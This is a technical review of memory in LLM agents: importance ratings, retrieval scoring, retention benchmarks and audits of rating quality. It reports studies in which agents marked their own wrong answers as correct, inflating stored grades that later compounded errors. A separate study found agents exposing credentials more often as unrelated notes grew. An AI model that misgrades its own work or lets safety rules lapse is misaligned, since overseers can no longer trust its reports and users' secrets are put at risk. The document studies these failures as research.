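Two of the agents did clearly worse when they kept storing unchecked work than when they stored no new memories. The best rule requires the right answers, which a deployed agent usually lacks.

Xiong and colleagues retrieved memories by similarity, so their results don't show whether importance ratings choose the wrong examples. They do suggest that an agent will often follow a bad example once it is in the prompt. The effect may be smaller for a simulated character's memories, because an agent is more likely to copy a worked solution than a remark about a quarrel.

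### When the agent grades its own past work

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, cited earlier for finding that agents overrate their own mistakes, also examines the later effects of the inflated scores. These scores are ratings of past success, not poignancy, but like importance ratings they can affect how the agent later uses a memory.

Asadolahi and colleagues argue that such an agent reinforces what it has most overvalued. They call this the Echo Gap. It requires not only that wrong memories have inflated grades, but also that those with a larger bias $b_i$ get more reuse $n_i$:

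$$\text{Cov}(b_i,n_i\mid U_i=0)>0$$

where $U_i=0$ marks a wrong memory.

Language models can overrate their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers to factual questions as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

The link between bias and reuse is less informative about agents than it looks, because it follows from the ranking formula. A wrong memory has a true usefulness of 0, so its bias equals its stored grade. If a program ranks memories by grade, it will reuse those with higher grades more often by design. The researchers report a positive association in stores ranked by grade but give no figure for it. Likewise, any retrieval score with an importance term will bring back an overrated memory more often, other things being equal.

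Their theory separates two ways for a high grade to do harm. The influence of a memory is its chance of retrieval $\pi(i)$ multiplied by the trust $\tau$ that the agent places in its grade $Q_i$:

$$\text{influence}(i)=\pi(i)\,\tau(Q_i)$$

To work out the effect on retrieval, they assume that the program draws memories with a probability proportional to $e^{Q_i/T}$, where a smaller $T$ favours high grades more strongly. Correct memories have a grade of 1, and inflation raises the grade of wrong ones from 0 to $b$. With $W$ wrong and $R$ correct memories, the share of retrievals that goes to wrong ones grows by the factor

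$$A=\frac{e^{b/T}\,(W+Re^{1/T})}{We^{b/T}+Re^{1/T}}$$

If an agent has 20 wrong memories and 80 correct ones, and $T=0.5$, the wrong memories get 3.3% of retrievals when grades are accurate. If inflation raises all their grades to 1, they get 20%, about six times as many and the same share as if memories were drawn at random. In this model, inflation removes the protection of accurate grades but never makes a wrong memory more likely to be retrieved than a correct one. Importance ratings can do worse, since a model can rate the memory of a quarrel above the more important memory of an allergy.

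The second kind of harm doesn't depend on ranking. If the agent sees a high grade beside a retrieved memory, it may trust the memory more. The main experiment tests this effect. An agent answered the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns a question into a database query. For each question, the program retrieved the four most similar past attempts and showed the agent their grades, but didn't use the grades for ranking. The experiment therefore can't show whether inflated scores cause repeated retrieval.

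The agent's error rate rose with the number of the four memories that were wrong attempts marked as correct, from 32% with none to 61% with all four. It also rose within each of three difficulty levels, which the researchers take to rule out difficulty as the explanation. Difficulty could still explain some of the rise, because if the model got all the most similar questions wrong, the new question may well be of a kind it gets wrong anyway.

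They also put the slope into a model of the whole loop. It predicts that eventually 45% of the attempts marked as correct will be wrong, close to the observed 42%. A version without feedback predicts 28%, so they conclude that errors compound. But the 28% assumes an error rate of 32%, which the agent had only on questions with clean retrieved memories. An otherwise identical agent without memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the grader passed that agent's wrong and right answers at the same rates as before (76% and 90%), about 43% of its approved answers would be wrong without any feedback. The match with the observed 42% is therefore not evidence of compounding.

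### A correction that needs independent evidence

The correction Asadolahi and colleagues propose, called LUCID, does have a measured effect. It changes a memory's grade from correct to wrong when the stored query shows signs of failure that a program can check without the right answer:

- The query crashes, runs out of time or returns different results on two identical runs.
- It returns nothing for a question that should have an answer.
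- It searches for a name or other text that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another memory.

These signs miss many wrong queries, but 90% of those they flag really are wrong, compared with about 46% of all stored queries. That precision is what counts. If correcting a wrong memory's grade gains $g$ on average and wrongly marking down a good one loses $h$, the rule helps when the precision $\rho$ satisfies

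$$\rho>\frac{h}{g+h}$$

The threshold is 50% if gain and loss are equal.

Accuracy averaged 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with memory that had inflated self-assigned grades, and 56.9% with LUCID. The last two differed only in the stored grades, so this is good evidence that the grades affected behaviour. LUCID's gain over self-graded memory was 1.9 points in one of the two runs and 3.9 in the other, so its size is uncertain.

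Asadolahi and colleagues explain why a second opinion from another model isn't enough. Suppose a correction moves each grade a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a checker's score. The checker's error consists of a part that repeats the original bias, $\beta b$, and an unrelated part, $\eta$. The variance of the bias after the correction is

$$\text{Var}(b')=\bigl(1-\alpha(1-\beta)\bigr)^2\,\text{Var}(b)+\alpha^2\,\text{Var}(\eta)$$

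If the checker repeats the original grader's bias in full, $\beta$ is 1, so the first term doesn't shrink and the correction only adds the checker's noise. A useful checker's ratings have to follow the true importance of memories, and its errors have to differ from the original grader's.

The checkers were compared on 300 stored factual answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. The correlation between stored grades and the truth started at 0.22, and the last column shows how much each checker improved it.

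| Checker | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the original bias | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

This store was unusually bad, with only 15 of the 144 answers marked as correct actually being correct, so the large improvement may not carry over to a better one. The principle should apply to importance ratings too, but the checks don't, because they depend on errors showing up early. A faulty query can crash as soon as the program runs it, but when a model rates a new door code 1 for importance, there is no independent evidence of the mistake until the agent needs the code.

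### Retrieved but not used

An agent can retrieve a memory every day without using it in any answer, or correctly retrieve a memory once and then give it far too much weight. *MEMCALIB* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures only how a model uses memories after retrieval. The study gives a model a question and a set of memories, and breaks the memories into single statements. Each statement has a proper level of use for that question: the model should ignore it, let it support part of the answer, or let it determine a main conclusion. Another model then judges how the answer used each statement. A human annotator agreed with 96.7% of a sample of 150 such judgements.

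On 1,500 test questions about health, coding and general matters, none of the nine models used memories well. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but gave every statement the right amount of influence in only 28.4% of its answers. It gave at least one statement too much influence in 53.3% of answers and at least one too little in 35.8%. Eight of the nine models gave too much influence more often than too little. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave at least one statement too much influence in 80.2% of its answers. These rates count whole answers with several statements each, so the error rate per statement is lower. The researchers also added irrelevant statements on purpose.

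The test used memories already in the prompt and did not involve importance ratings. It is relevant to perseveration because it suggests that models often fail to filter out irrelevant memories that retrieval supplies. If the quarrel is in the prompt for a calendar question, it has a fair chance of affecting the answer, which the agent then stores. If the model ignores the quarrel, it produces no new memories about it, but the program still resets the quarrel's recency.

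Showing the model its memories' scores could make the problem worse. The BIRD agent saw these grades, whereas the Smallville reflection prompt printed by Park and colleagues lists only the memories' text. In a design like Smallville's, an importance rating affects which memories reach the model but can't directly affect how far the model trusts them.

### Has anyone seen it happen?

Nobody seems to have published a case showing that a wrong importance rating kept the same memory coming back. The recency loop follows from the scoring rule, so it will occur in any program that uses the rule and meets the numerical conditions, but it is not known how often real memory stores meet them. Experiments support two other parts of the explanation, that agents imitate retrieved work and that stored conclusions can harm later tasks, but those experiments used task-solving agents without importance ratings.

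There also seem to be no documented cases of simulated characters fixating on the same memories. The closest example in *Generative Agents* is Klaus, who would eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1 pm if he had no plan for the day. Park and colleagues attribute this to the lack of planning, and they fixed it by storing plans in memory. The retrieval failures they describe are of the opposite kind, in which characters failed to retrieve memories they needed.

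Fixation would be hard to recognise from behaviour alone. Isabella spent two days inviting people to her Valentine's Day party and decorating the café for it, and the researchers counted this as a success because she was supposed to care about the party. An agent may talk about one subject all day because a memory has a faulty importance rating, because the model gives one memory too much influence, or because the agent has a good reason to.

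A researcher could use retrieval logs to tell these explanations apart. They could run the same agent twice from the same store, raise the rating of one everyday memory from 3 to 8 in one run, and count how often each run retrieves that memory and how many later records mention it. Repeating both runs with recency measured from the memory's creation would show how much of the difference comes from measuring recency from its last retrieval.

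## Are ordinary but necessary facts lost, and does the importance term help?

Prompt space is limited, so an agent that keeps retrieving memories of a quarrel may miss the new time of a meeting. Researchers could test whether importance ratings cause such losses by comparing how much gold evidence an agent has available with and without the ratings. The closest published test is *Learning What to Remember*, a retention study by Kang, Liu and colleagues. There, a Generative Agents score with model-rated importance kept about as much gold evidence as a rule that kept the newest messages.

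### A store with room for a few messages

Kang and colleagues worked through the questions about long conversations from two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, taking each conversation's questions in time order. At each question, their program ranked the stored messages together with those that had arrived since the last question. It kept the highest-ranked messages that fit under a token limit and discarded the rest, so later questions could not use them. The researchers checked whether the kept messages included the question's gold evidence.

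The storage limits are very tight. On LoCoMo, the evidence for one question averages about 60 tokens, and the store holds 32, 64 or 128 tokens. On LongMemEval, the evidence averages about 587 tokens, and the store holds 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens.

The researchers tested two versions of the Generative Agents score. Both calculate recency and relevance the same way, but one takes importance from hand-written rules and the other from a model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model rated each message at temperature 0, with up to three messages before and after it as context. It was given the prompt that reuses the 2023 examples of tidying a room and asking out a crush.

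The table gives recall, the share of a question's gold evidence that the store held, with the standard deviation across test runs.

| Method | LoCoMo, 32 tokens | LoCoMo, 64 | LoCoMo, 128 | LongMemEval, 256 | LongMemEval, 512 | LongMemEval, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest messages | 0.032 ± 0.018 | 0.063 ± 0.029 | 0.098 ± 0.032 | 0.054 ± 0.040 | 0.120 ± 0.095 | 0.246 ± 0.143 |
| Generative Agents, model ratings | 0.028 ± 0.017 | 0.059 ± 0.030 | 0.100 ± 0.026 | 0.051 ± 0.040 | 0.129 ± 0.087 | 0.267 ± 0.138 |
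| Generative Agents, hand-written rules | 0.035 ± 0.014 | 0.075 ± 0.024 | 0.130 ± 0.024 | 0.082 ± 0.061 | 0.179 ± 0.106 | 0.312 ± 0.137 |
| Mixed-Score (hand-built) | 0.104 ± 0.036 | 0.221 ± 0.052 | 0.401 ± 0.052 | 0.319 ± 0.138 | 0.452 ± 0.167 | 0.542 ± 0.155 |
| Learned policy | 0.143 ± 0.034 | 0.347 ± 0.015 | 0.561 ± 0.086 | 0.617 ± 0.086 | 0.739 ± 0.038 | 0.809 ± 0.048 |

Necessary facts are lost. At 128 tokens on LoCoMo, the score with model ratings lost nine tenths of the evidence, but the newest-messages rule, which doesn't use importance, lost about as much. The two never differ by more than 0.021, and the score with model ratings does worse at three of the six limits.

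The hand-written rules beat the model's ratings at all six limits. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, because only the source of the importance score changes, but the differences are small. At 128 tokens on LoCoMo, the gap is 0.030. If the five test splits were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.024^2+0.026^2}{5}}\approx 0.016$$

so the gap is a little under two standard errors. On LongMemEval at 256 tokens, it is less than one. The six results also reuse the same conversations, so they don't amount to six independent confirmations. A comparison conversation by conversation would be more sensitive, since some conversations are harder for every method, but the paper doesn't give one for these two versions.

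The gap between either version and the better methods is too large to be noise. On LoCoMo at 128 tokens, Mixed-Score kept four times as much evidence as the score with model ratings.

### What the better methods use

Mixed-Score contains no importance rating at all. It scores message $i$ as

$$\text{MS}_i=\phi_i\left(w_r\,\text{Rec}_i+w_q\,\text{Qov}_i+w_e\,\text{Ent}_i+w_s\,\text{Ses}_i+w_u\,\text{Spk}_i-w_c\frac{s_i}{B}\right)$$

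On LoCoMo, Qov, the share of the question's words that also occur in the message, has the largest weight, 0.56. Recency (Rec) has a weight of 0.22, and the overlap in names and other entities (Ent) has 0.12. Messages from the latest session (Ses) get a bonus of 0.06, and messages from the user (Spk) get 0.02. The last term penalises a message for its size $s_i$ relative to the limit $B$, with a weight of 0.06.

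The freshness multiplier $\phi_i$ falls slowly for messages labelled stable and quickly for those labelled temporary. After 50 steps, it is about 0.76 for a stable message and close to 0 for a temporary one.

The learned policy is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 16 units. It estimates the probability that each message is gold evidence for the current question, using signals like those in Mixed-Score and the Mixed-Score value itself. It can leave part of the store empty when no message looks useful. At 128 tokens on LoCoMo, it filled 83% of the store, and a fifth of what it kept was evidence. The model-rated Generative Agents score filled 98% of the store, but only 1.2% of the kept messages were evidence.

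Most of the network's advantage seems to come from training on evidence labels. Its recall fell only from 0.561 to 0.550 without the Mixed-Score value as an input. A network of the same design reached a recall of 0.460 when it was instead trained to imitate a teacher that had used the gold evidence to improve Mixed-Score's choices.

The researchers trained the network on some conversations and tested it on others from the same benchmark, so it could learn what that benchmark's questions are usually about. Training such a network for a deployed assistant would require a record of which memories its answers had needed. The researchers also didn't try the importance ratings as an input to the network, so it is unclear whether the ratings contain anything useful that the other signals lack.

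### Noteworthy memories and needed ones

Kang and colleagues argue that results with model ratings were poor because the ratings capture how noteworthy a memory is in general, as an emotional event would be, while the benchmark tests whether the memory is evidence for a particular question. This explanation fits the rating prompt, whose scale runs from "mundane" to "life-changing", but it fits some of their own results less well.

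The hand-written rules also favour emotional events, yet they did somewhat better than the model. This suggests that a preference for emotion isn't the main fault, since it should have hurt both versions. However, the paper doesn't list all the rules, and the unlisted ones may have offset this preference.

The near-tie with the newest-messages rule is also odd, because the Generative Agents score includes relevance. Mixed-Score does well largely by matching messages to the question, so adding any reasonable relevance term to recency should have raised recall. The importance ratings may have added enough noise to cancel that gain, which would be strong evidence against them. Alternatively, relevance may have had a small weight or worked poorly in this implementation, in which case the result has little to do with importance. The paper doesn't report the weights, so we can't tell which explanation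 is right.

The ratings are static, as the researchers also object, but so is any score an agent assigns before it knows the question. Relevance is meant to link memories to the question. A static rating could still help by estimating how likely a memory is to be needed at all.

The study's theoretical part shows why such an estimate is useful. The researchers built artificial cases with six memories and nine steps, small enough that they could calculate the best possible policy exactly. When the questions shifted midway from one group of memories to another, a policy that made the best choice for each step alone fell 31.5% short of the optimum, because it discarded memories that later questions needed. Mixed-Score, which also ranks by the current step, fell only 11.3% short and the learned policy 10.1%, so these cases don't show how much a rating of future need would add.

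The researchers could easily test this explanation directly, because they have a rating for every message and a label showing which messages were evidence. They could report how often messages rated 2 were evidence compared with messages rated 8. They could also replace each rating with the number of questions that need the message, then measure recall again. A sharp rise in recall would mean the problem is what the model rates, while continued low recall would mean that even a perfect static rating is of little use here.

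### Other explanations for the gap

One possible cause is tuning. The researchers tuned Mixed-Score's weights on training conversations from each benchmark, but they don't mention doing the same for the Generative Agents score. A fairly small change in that score's weights might have helped a lot.

The study also tests retention, whereas the Smallville agents kept everything. A message that ranks just below the cutoff for one question is lost to all later ones, so errors accumulate as they wouldn't if every message were kept. Other work suggests that deletion is the risky step. In an audit for *MEMOIR*, pruning memories by their estimated usefulness destroyed needed evidence in 63.6% to 83.9% of the operations examined. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that aggressive pruning can erase rare but essential knowledge. But a system with room to keep everything may lose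 little by doing so. Switching off the forgetting mechanism in *HeLa-Mem* (2026), a memory system that links related memories, barely changed its results on LoCoMo, which the paper attributes to the shortness of the conversations.

Whether an importance rating helps may depend as much on the benchmark as on the method. LoCoMo has ten conversations of about 600 turns, with roughly 200 questions for each. If every question depended on a different turn, a third of all turns would be needed once, and no static rating could separate memories well because so many would be about equally useful. Anderson and Schooler expected that in ordinary life, by contrast, a few memories are needed often and most hardly ever. An importance rating can help more there, provided it picks out the right memories.

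### Generative Agents scoring in a coding agent

*Measure Before You Manage* studies the same question in software repair, but has the model rate memories for future relevance instead of poignancy. If the prompt's wording were the main problem, this prompt should work better.

The researchers ran a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 on bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, with six memory policies. Only 8 of the 24 tasks have complete runs under all six policies. Runs on the other tasks stopped early, mostly because the program couldn't fit its context under the token cap. The study has no valid measure of whether the agent fixed the bugs. Instead, it counts how often the agent repeats a tool call with the same inputs, which may be a sign that it has lost track of something. Some repeats are sensible, such as running a test again after an edit.

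The most informative comparison for the Generative Agents score is with first-in-first-out, which prioritizes the newest records. Both policies choose from the same records and pack them into the prompt with the same code, so they differ mainly in how they rank them. The Generative Agents score averaged 0.75 repeated calls per task, compared with 1.125 for first-in-first-out. That is 0.375 fewer calls, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.25 fewer to 0.375 more (exact test, $p=0.75$).

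The whole difference comes from one task, on which the agent repeated three calls with first-in-first-out and none with the Generative Agents score. On the other seven tasks combined, it repeated six calls with each policy.

The added work is clearer than the benefit. Runs with the Generative Agents score needed the 285 rating calls and took longer on all eight tasks, by 67 seconds on average. Some of that extra time may have come from different tool use rather than the ratings.

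Truncating long records could have made the ratings worse. The program sent the rating model only the first and last 256 tokens of each long record, so an error message in the middle of a long test log would not have affected the log's rating.

The study used so few tasks that this is only weak evidence that the score doesn't help. It also compared whole policies, so it provides no evidence about the importance term alone. Even if the score had clearly performed better, the improvement might have come entirely from relevance, which has a larger weight.

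### Removing only the importance term

The Smallville evaluation didn't isolate the effect of the importance term. One way to do so is to give every memory the same rating and leave everything else unchanged. A useful second control would be to shuffle the ratings among the memories, which keeps their distribution but removes any link between a rating and its memory. If shuffled ratings worked as well as the real ones, the model's judgement would not be improving retrieval.

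Neither Kang and colleagues nor the coding-agent researchers ran these controls. *MEMOIR* compares the same retriever with and without an importance score, but bases that score on how useful a memory has been in past answers. On 1,905 LoCoMo questions, adding the score raised the share of gold evidence found among the top five memories by 1.50 percentage points. The complete system beat plain cosine similarity by 11.92 points, so most of its gain came from other parts. The result shows that an importance term based on actual use can help a little, but not that a rating the model assigns at storage would do the same.

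The best evidence in favour of an importance score comes from people chatting with a bot. Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2024), in *Should RAG Chatbots Forget Unimportant Conversations?*, had seventeen participants hold four half-hour conversations with each of three chatbots. The first stored everything. The second, modelled on an earlier system called MemoryBank, kept about 10% of its memories, chosen by how often and how recently it had used them. The third, LUFY, also kept about 10%, but chose them by a broader importance score:

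$$\text{importance}=e^{-\Delta t/S}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time since the last retrieval, and $S$ is a memory's strength, a weighted sum of several measures. These include emotional arousal, as scored by a separate classifier (weight 2.76), the number of times the memory has come first in retrieval (1.02), and a language model's importance rating (0.44). During retrieval, LUFY also adds 0.1 times the importance rating to the cosine similarity. This has more effect than the small weight suggests, because LUFY considers only memories with a similarity of at least 0.8. Their similarities can differ by at most 0.2, so importance can make up for half of the possible difference.

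Annotators rated the fourth conversation at 3.80 out of 5 overall for LUFY, 3.50 for the bot that kept everything and 3.36 for the one modelled on MemoryBank. Participants' messages were also more positive with LUFY. LUFY and the MemoryBank-style bot kept the same share of memories, so LUFY's advantage over that bot presumably comes from which memories it kept and how it ranked them.

This supports using importance scores in social conversation, specifically scores that favour emotion, though favouring emotion counts as a fault when the test is a factual question. It supports model ratings much less, because one extra unit of arousal adds as much to a memory's strength as six extra units of the model's rating. Sumida and colleagues put the measures on a common scale before fitting these weights, so the units are comparable. But if emotional messages also tend to get high model ratings, the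 weight on arousal may include some of what both measures predict.

Annotators marked the most important tenth of 300 exchanges from recorded conversations, and the researchers fitted the first three weights to those labels. The weights therefore reflect what people call important, which may differ from what is needed in a later conversation.

### How much do retrieval errors matter?

Even a badly wrong rating would matter little if agents could usually answer without the missing memory. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) measured how often they can't. None of the systems in the study uses importance ratings, so the results apply only indirectly.

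The experiment combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of retrieving them. The program stored raw pieces of conversation, facts extracted by a model, or a summary of each session. It then retrieved five memories by cosine similarity, by keyword matching, or by a hybrid method in which GPT-5.2 picked the best from both lists. GPT-5-mini used the retrieved memories to answer 1,540 LoCoMo questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

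| What the program stores | Cosine similarity | Keywords | Hybrid with model reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that how an agent retrieves memories matters far more than how it writes them. They report that the retrieval method shifts accuracy by 14 to 23 points and the writing method by only 3 to 8. Their table gives wider ranges, 10.6 to 27.9 points for retrieval and 7.8 to 13.3 for writing. Retrieval still has the larger effect, but this depends heavily on the poor results of keyword matching. Switching between cosine similarity and the hybrid method changes accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, while the choice of what to store changes it by almost 8.

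They also classified the wrong answers. On 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the system, the agent failed because the retrieved memories didn't contain enough information. It had a relevant memory but still answered wrongly on only 4% to 8%. The first category includes cases in which the detail was lost when the memory was written, and an importance rating can't help retrieve a detail that was never stored.

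These results suggest that importance ratings could hurt retrieval more than they help it. With raw conversation and cosine similarity, 15.8% of questions failed because the needed information wasn't retrieved. Having a strong model read the question and rerank the candidates reduced this to 11.4%. An importance rating is made before the question is known, so it will probably help less than that. A poor ranking can do much more damage, as with keyword matching, where 35.3% of questions failed for this reason.

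The finding that agents rarely misuse a relevant memory is compatible with the MEMCALIB results, in which most answers gave some memory the wrong amount of influence, because the two studies count different things. An answer can give too much space to an irrelevant memory and still contain the fact needed to answer the question.

### Allergies, standing rules and other quiet facts

Benchmark questions are least likely to test the facts that matter most here. LoCoMo's questions usually mention the topic of the memory needed to answer them. A request such as "can you book a table for dinner?" doesn't mention allergies, yet the answer depends on them. A rating independent of the question should be most valuable for requests like this, and the alternatives that did well on LoCoMo look weakest for them.

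Mixed-Score, for example, would handle a sesame allergy badly. Suppose the user once wrote "I just found out I'm allergic to sesame". The message shares no words with the dinner request, so it gets nothing from the term with the largest weight. When no model has labelled the messages, the program uses simple cues such as "just" to decide which ones are temporary. It would then treat the allergy as temporary, and after 50 steps the message's freshness and overall score would be practically zero. If the message were labelled stable, it would keep three quarters of its score, but that score would still be low.

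LUFY could lose such facts for a different reason. After each session, Sumida and colleagues asked participants to write three questions about things they wanted the chatbot to remember, such as "Where is my hometown?" A hometown is a calm, useful fact that an arousal score would tend to discard. The researchers report that LUFY's retrieval precision was over 17% better than that of the bot that kept everything. But precision can rise when a system deletes most of its memories, even if it needed some of them. A better measure of neglect would be how many of the participants' facts were kept.

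Unfinished intentions are another kind of undramatic memory. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that stores things it means to do later and acts on them at the right time. In one test, the researchers made it drop all pending intentions whenever a new event arrived. Its Set-F1, a score lowered by both missed and unnecessary actions, fell by 2.17 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.91 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Cutting the links between intentions and the evidence behind them did more harm, lowering Haiku's score by 8.45 points and more than doubling its false alarms. The first test deleted every intention regardless of importance, so it measures the effect of forgetting intentions but not how often importance ratings would cause it.

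Retrieving an old fact can also displace a newer one. *Remembering More, Risking More* gives an example from an office assistant working on real company emails. An email thread asked the assistant to confirm a postal address and included a corrected ZIP code, but the assistant used the old code from its memory. The two codes are equally mundane, so they would get about the same importance score even if the ratings were perfectly consistent.

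The same study offers indirect evidence on standing rules. Its researchers gave agents that keep their memory in plain text files up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes, then had them carry out 20 routine developer tasks in which they should not expose passwords or other credentials. For every combination of model and platform tested, violations became more frequent as the notes grew. The researchers suggest that safety instructions lose influence as other material accumulates. These agents don't use importance ratings, and something other than the length of the notes may also have contributed, since many concerned configurations and services. If the researchers are right, an agent may still break a rule that a high importance rating has brought into the prompt.

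Some developers avoid the problem by not ranking such rules. In *Measure Before You Manage*, the program always keeps instructions in the prompt and ranks only other records for the remaining space. This protects a rule that arrives as an instruction, such as "never edit the test files", but not an allergy that a user mentions in passing, because the program stores that as an ordinary message.

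## Can better prompts and scales correct the ratings?

A developer who can't skip ranking can try to improve the ratings by changing the prompt, averaging several ratings or comparing memories with each other. Which fix is worth trying depends on what is wrong in that agent, so it makes sense to measure that first.

SF-AMS and A-MAC score agent memories, but most of the evidence on averaging and comparison comes from models that judge answers, essays or papers, so it may not fully apply to memory ratings.

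### An audit to run first

The audit starts by having the model rate a sample of stored memories several times with the agent's real prompt. Rating 200 memories five times each takes 1,000 short calls. A random sample would contain mostly trivial memories, such as those about pastries and empty refrigerators, so the developer should add memories the agent needed for past tasks. Some of the repeats should reword the memory, because repeating an identical prompt at temperature 0 hides the noise in the ratings.

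*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of models that grade exam answers, measures agreement with the intraclass correlation and splits the variation in scores between answers, judges and their interaction. A similar split for memories is

$$\text{Var}(\text{rating})=\sigma^2_{\text{memory}}+\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}+\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$$

Only the first term reflects real differences between memories. Checking the least stable memories one by one is also worthwhile, since an average can hide them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The rate for the median pair was only 4% or 6%, depending on the model, but for the worst pairs it was 46% and 56%.

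Next, the developer plots the ratings to see whether they crowd on a few values, and compares them with which memories later tasks needed. People should decide what each task needed by reading the store, or at least the combined results of several search methods. Counting what the agent retrieved would be circular, because the ratings influenced that. A convenient measure is the AUC, the chance that a needed memory has a higher rating than an unneeded one, with ties counting half:

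$$\text{AUC}=P(r_{\text{needed}}>r_{\text{unneeded}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{needed}}=r_{\text{unneeded}})$$

A value of 0.5 means that the ratings carry no information about need.

Finally, the developer replays logged queries with the real ratings and again with every rating set to the same number. Suppose 100 queries retrieve ten memories each, and using the real ratings replaces 240 of those 1,000 memories. If the agent needed 12 of the added memories and 30 of the removed ones, it would do better without the ratings.

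| Result | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the same memory vary widely | Noise | Averages or expected values |
| Most ratings share two or three values | Compression | New anchors, expected values or comparisons |
| Ratings are steady, but the AUC is near 0.5 | The model rates the wrong property, or the text doesn't reveal future need | A future-use prompt, more context or rating at query time |
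| The top results hardly change without the ratings | The term has little influence | Dropping the term, which saves the calls |
| The ratings push out more needed memories than they bring in | The term does harm | A weight of zero until a repair passes the same test |

The replay tests each query separately, so it doesn't measure how retrieval gets worse over many queries as each retrieval resets a memory's recency.

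### Asking about future use

The easiest fix is to have the prompt ask how likely a memory is to help with a later task and how much would go wrong without it, rather than how poignant it is. This needs no extra model calls.

*Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt of this kind in A-MAC, a system that decides which memories to store. The model rates whether a memory is actionable, supports likely follow-up questions, or records a lasting constraint or preference. Removing this rating lowered A-MAC's F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.583 to 0.560. The published figures are consistent with a test containing 36 needed memories. If so, storing five more unneeded memories would lower F1 by about as much.

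The future-use rating seems to help a little, but the test didn't compare it with a poignancy rating. The coding agent prompted to rate future relevance didn't clearly benefit. I still expect switching to future use to help an assistant that is currently prompted to rate poignancy, because a door code would then have some chance of a high rating.

Predicting use from text alone is hard, though. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a test by Huang in which GPT-4o-mini rated the disruption potential of papers from their titles and abstracts. The ratings identified the 2% of papers most cited within the same conference with an AUC of 0.424, which is worse than chance (0.5). Disruption is different from citations, so the test also shows how poorly ratings can predict one property when the prompt asks about a related one.

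### Anchors and context from the agent's own work

A developer can also replace the break-up and the toothbrush with examples from the agent's logs, rated by how much they turned out to matter. For an office assistant, a remark about the weather might be a 1, a room change for one meeting a 4, a new door code a 7 and a serious allergy a 10. The middle examples are probably the most useful, because the Smallville prompt has none. The extra examples make the prompt slightly longer.

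The evidence for anchors is mixed. When Kim and colleagues told a judge what deserves the top score, its scores became much steadier for mathematics but less so for open-ended answers, and Haldar and Hockenmaier saw no gain from worked examples. Anchors can also introduce errors. The prompt in *SF-AMS* divides the scale from 0 to 1 into seven bands and places "time-sensitive temporary information" between 0.20 and 0.40, below a moderately important technical discussion. A memory that a meeting has moved to room 12 therefore gets a low score, even if the assistant needs the room number that afternoon.

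Changing the number of points on the scale does not reliably correct the ratings. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of dataset and judge model. Each range agreed best with people in at least one combination. A scoring method chosen on one part of the data did better on another part than always using 1–5 or 1–10, so a developer should use the audit data to choose the scale.

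A prompt can also include background about the person. Without it, the model can't tell whether "No more dairy" is a note about a shopping list or a medical rule. *Towards the "Digital Me"* gives the model such background but reports no ratings made without it, so the benefit is unknown. The background also adds text to every rating call, and it can go out of date. If Martin's profile still lists football after he has switched to the gym, the model may overrate new football memories, and those ratings will stay in the store after someone corrects the profile.

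### Averages and expected values

If the errors in repeated ratings are independent, averaging $k$ of them divides the noise by $\sqrt{k}$, so five ratings remove a little over half of it. But this requires many more calls for an agent that rates everything. In *Measure Before You Manage*, five ratings per memory would have raised the number of rating calls from 285 to 1,425.

Averaging several runs doesn't correct an error that they all share. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) tested three ways of prompting a model to score answers about music. One method produced very similar scores in every run, but those scores matched teachers' scores less closely than another method's did. Taking the median of several runs helped only slightly, because the scores were already fairly stable.

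Using several different models helps less than one might hope. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of six small judges correlated and found an average of about 0.78. If all the errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the error variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)=\sigma^2\left(0.78+\frac{0.22}{6}\right)\approx 0.82\,\sigma^2$$

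Six models would then reduce the typical error by only about 10%, and no number of similar models could reduce it by more than 12%.

The expected rating is a cheaper way to get some of the benefit. The program reads the probability $p_r$ that the model gives each possible rating $r$ and stores

$$\bar r=\sum_r r\,p_r$$

instead of the most likely number. This takes one call, but the developer needs access to the probabilities, which not every model service provides.

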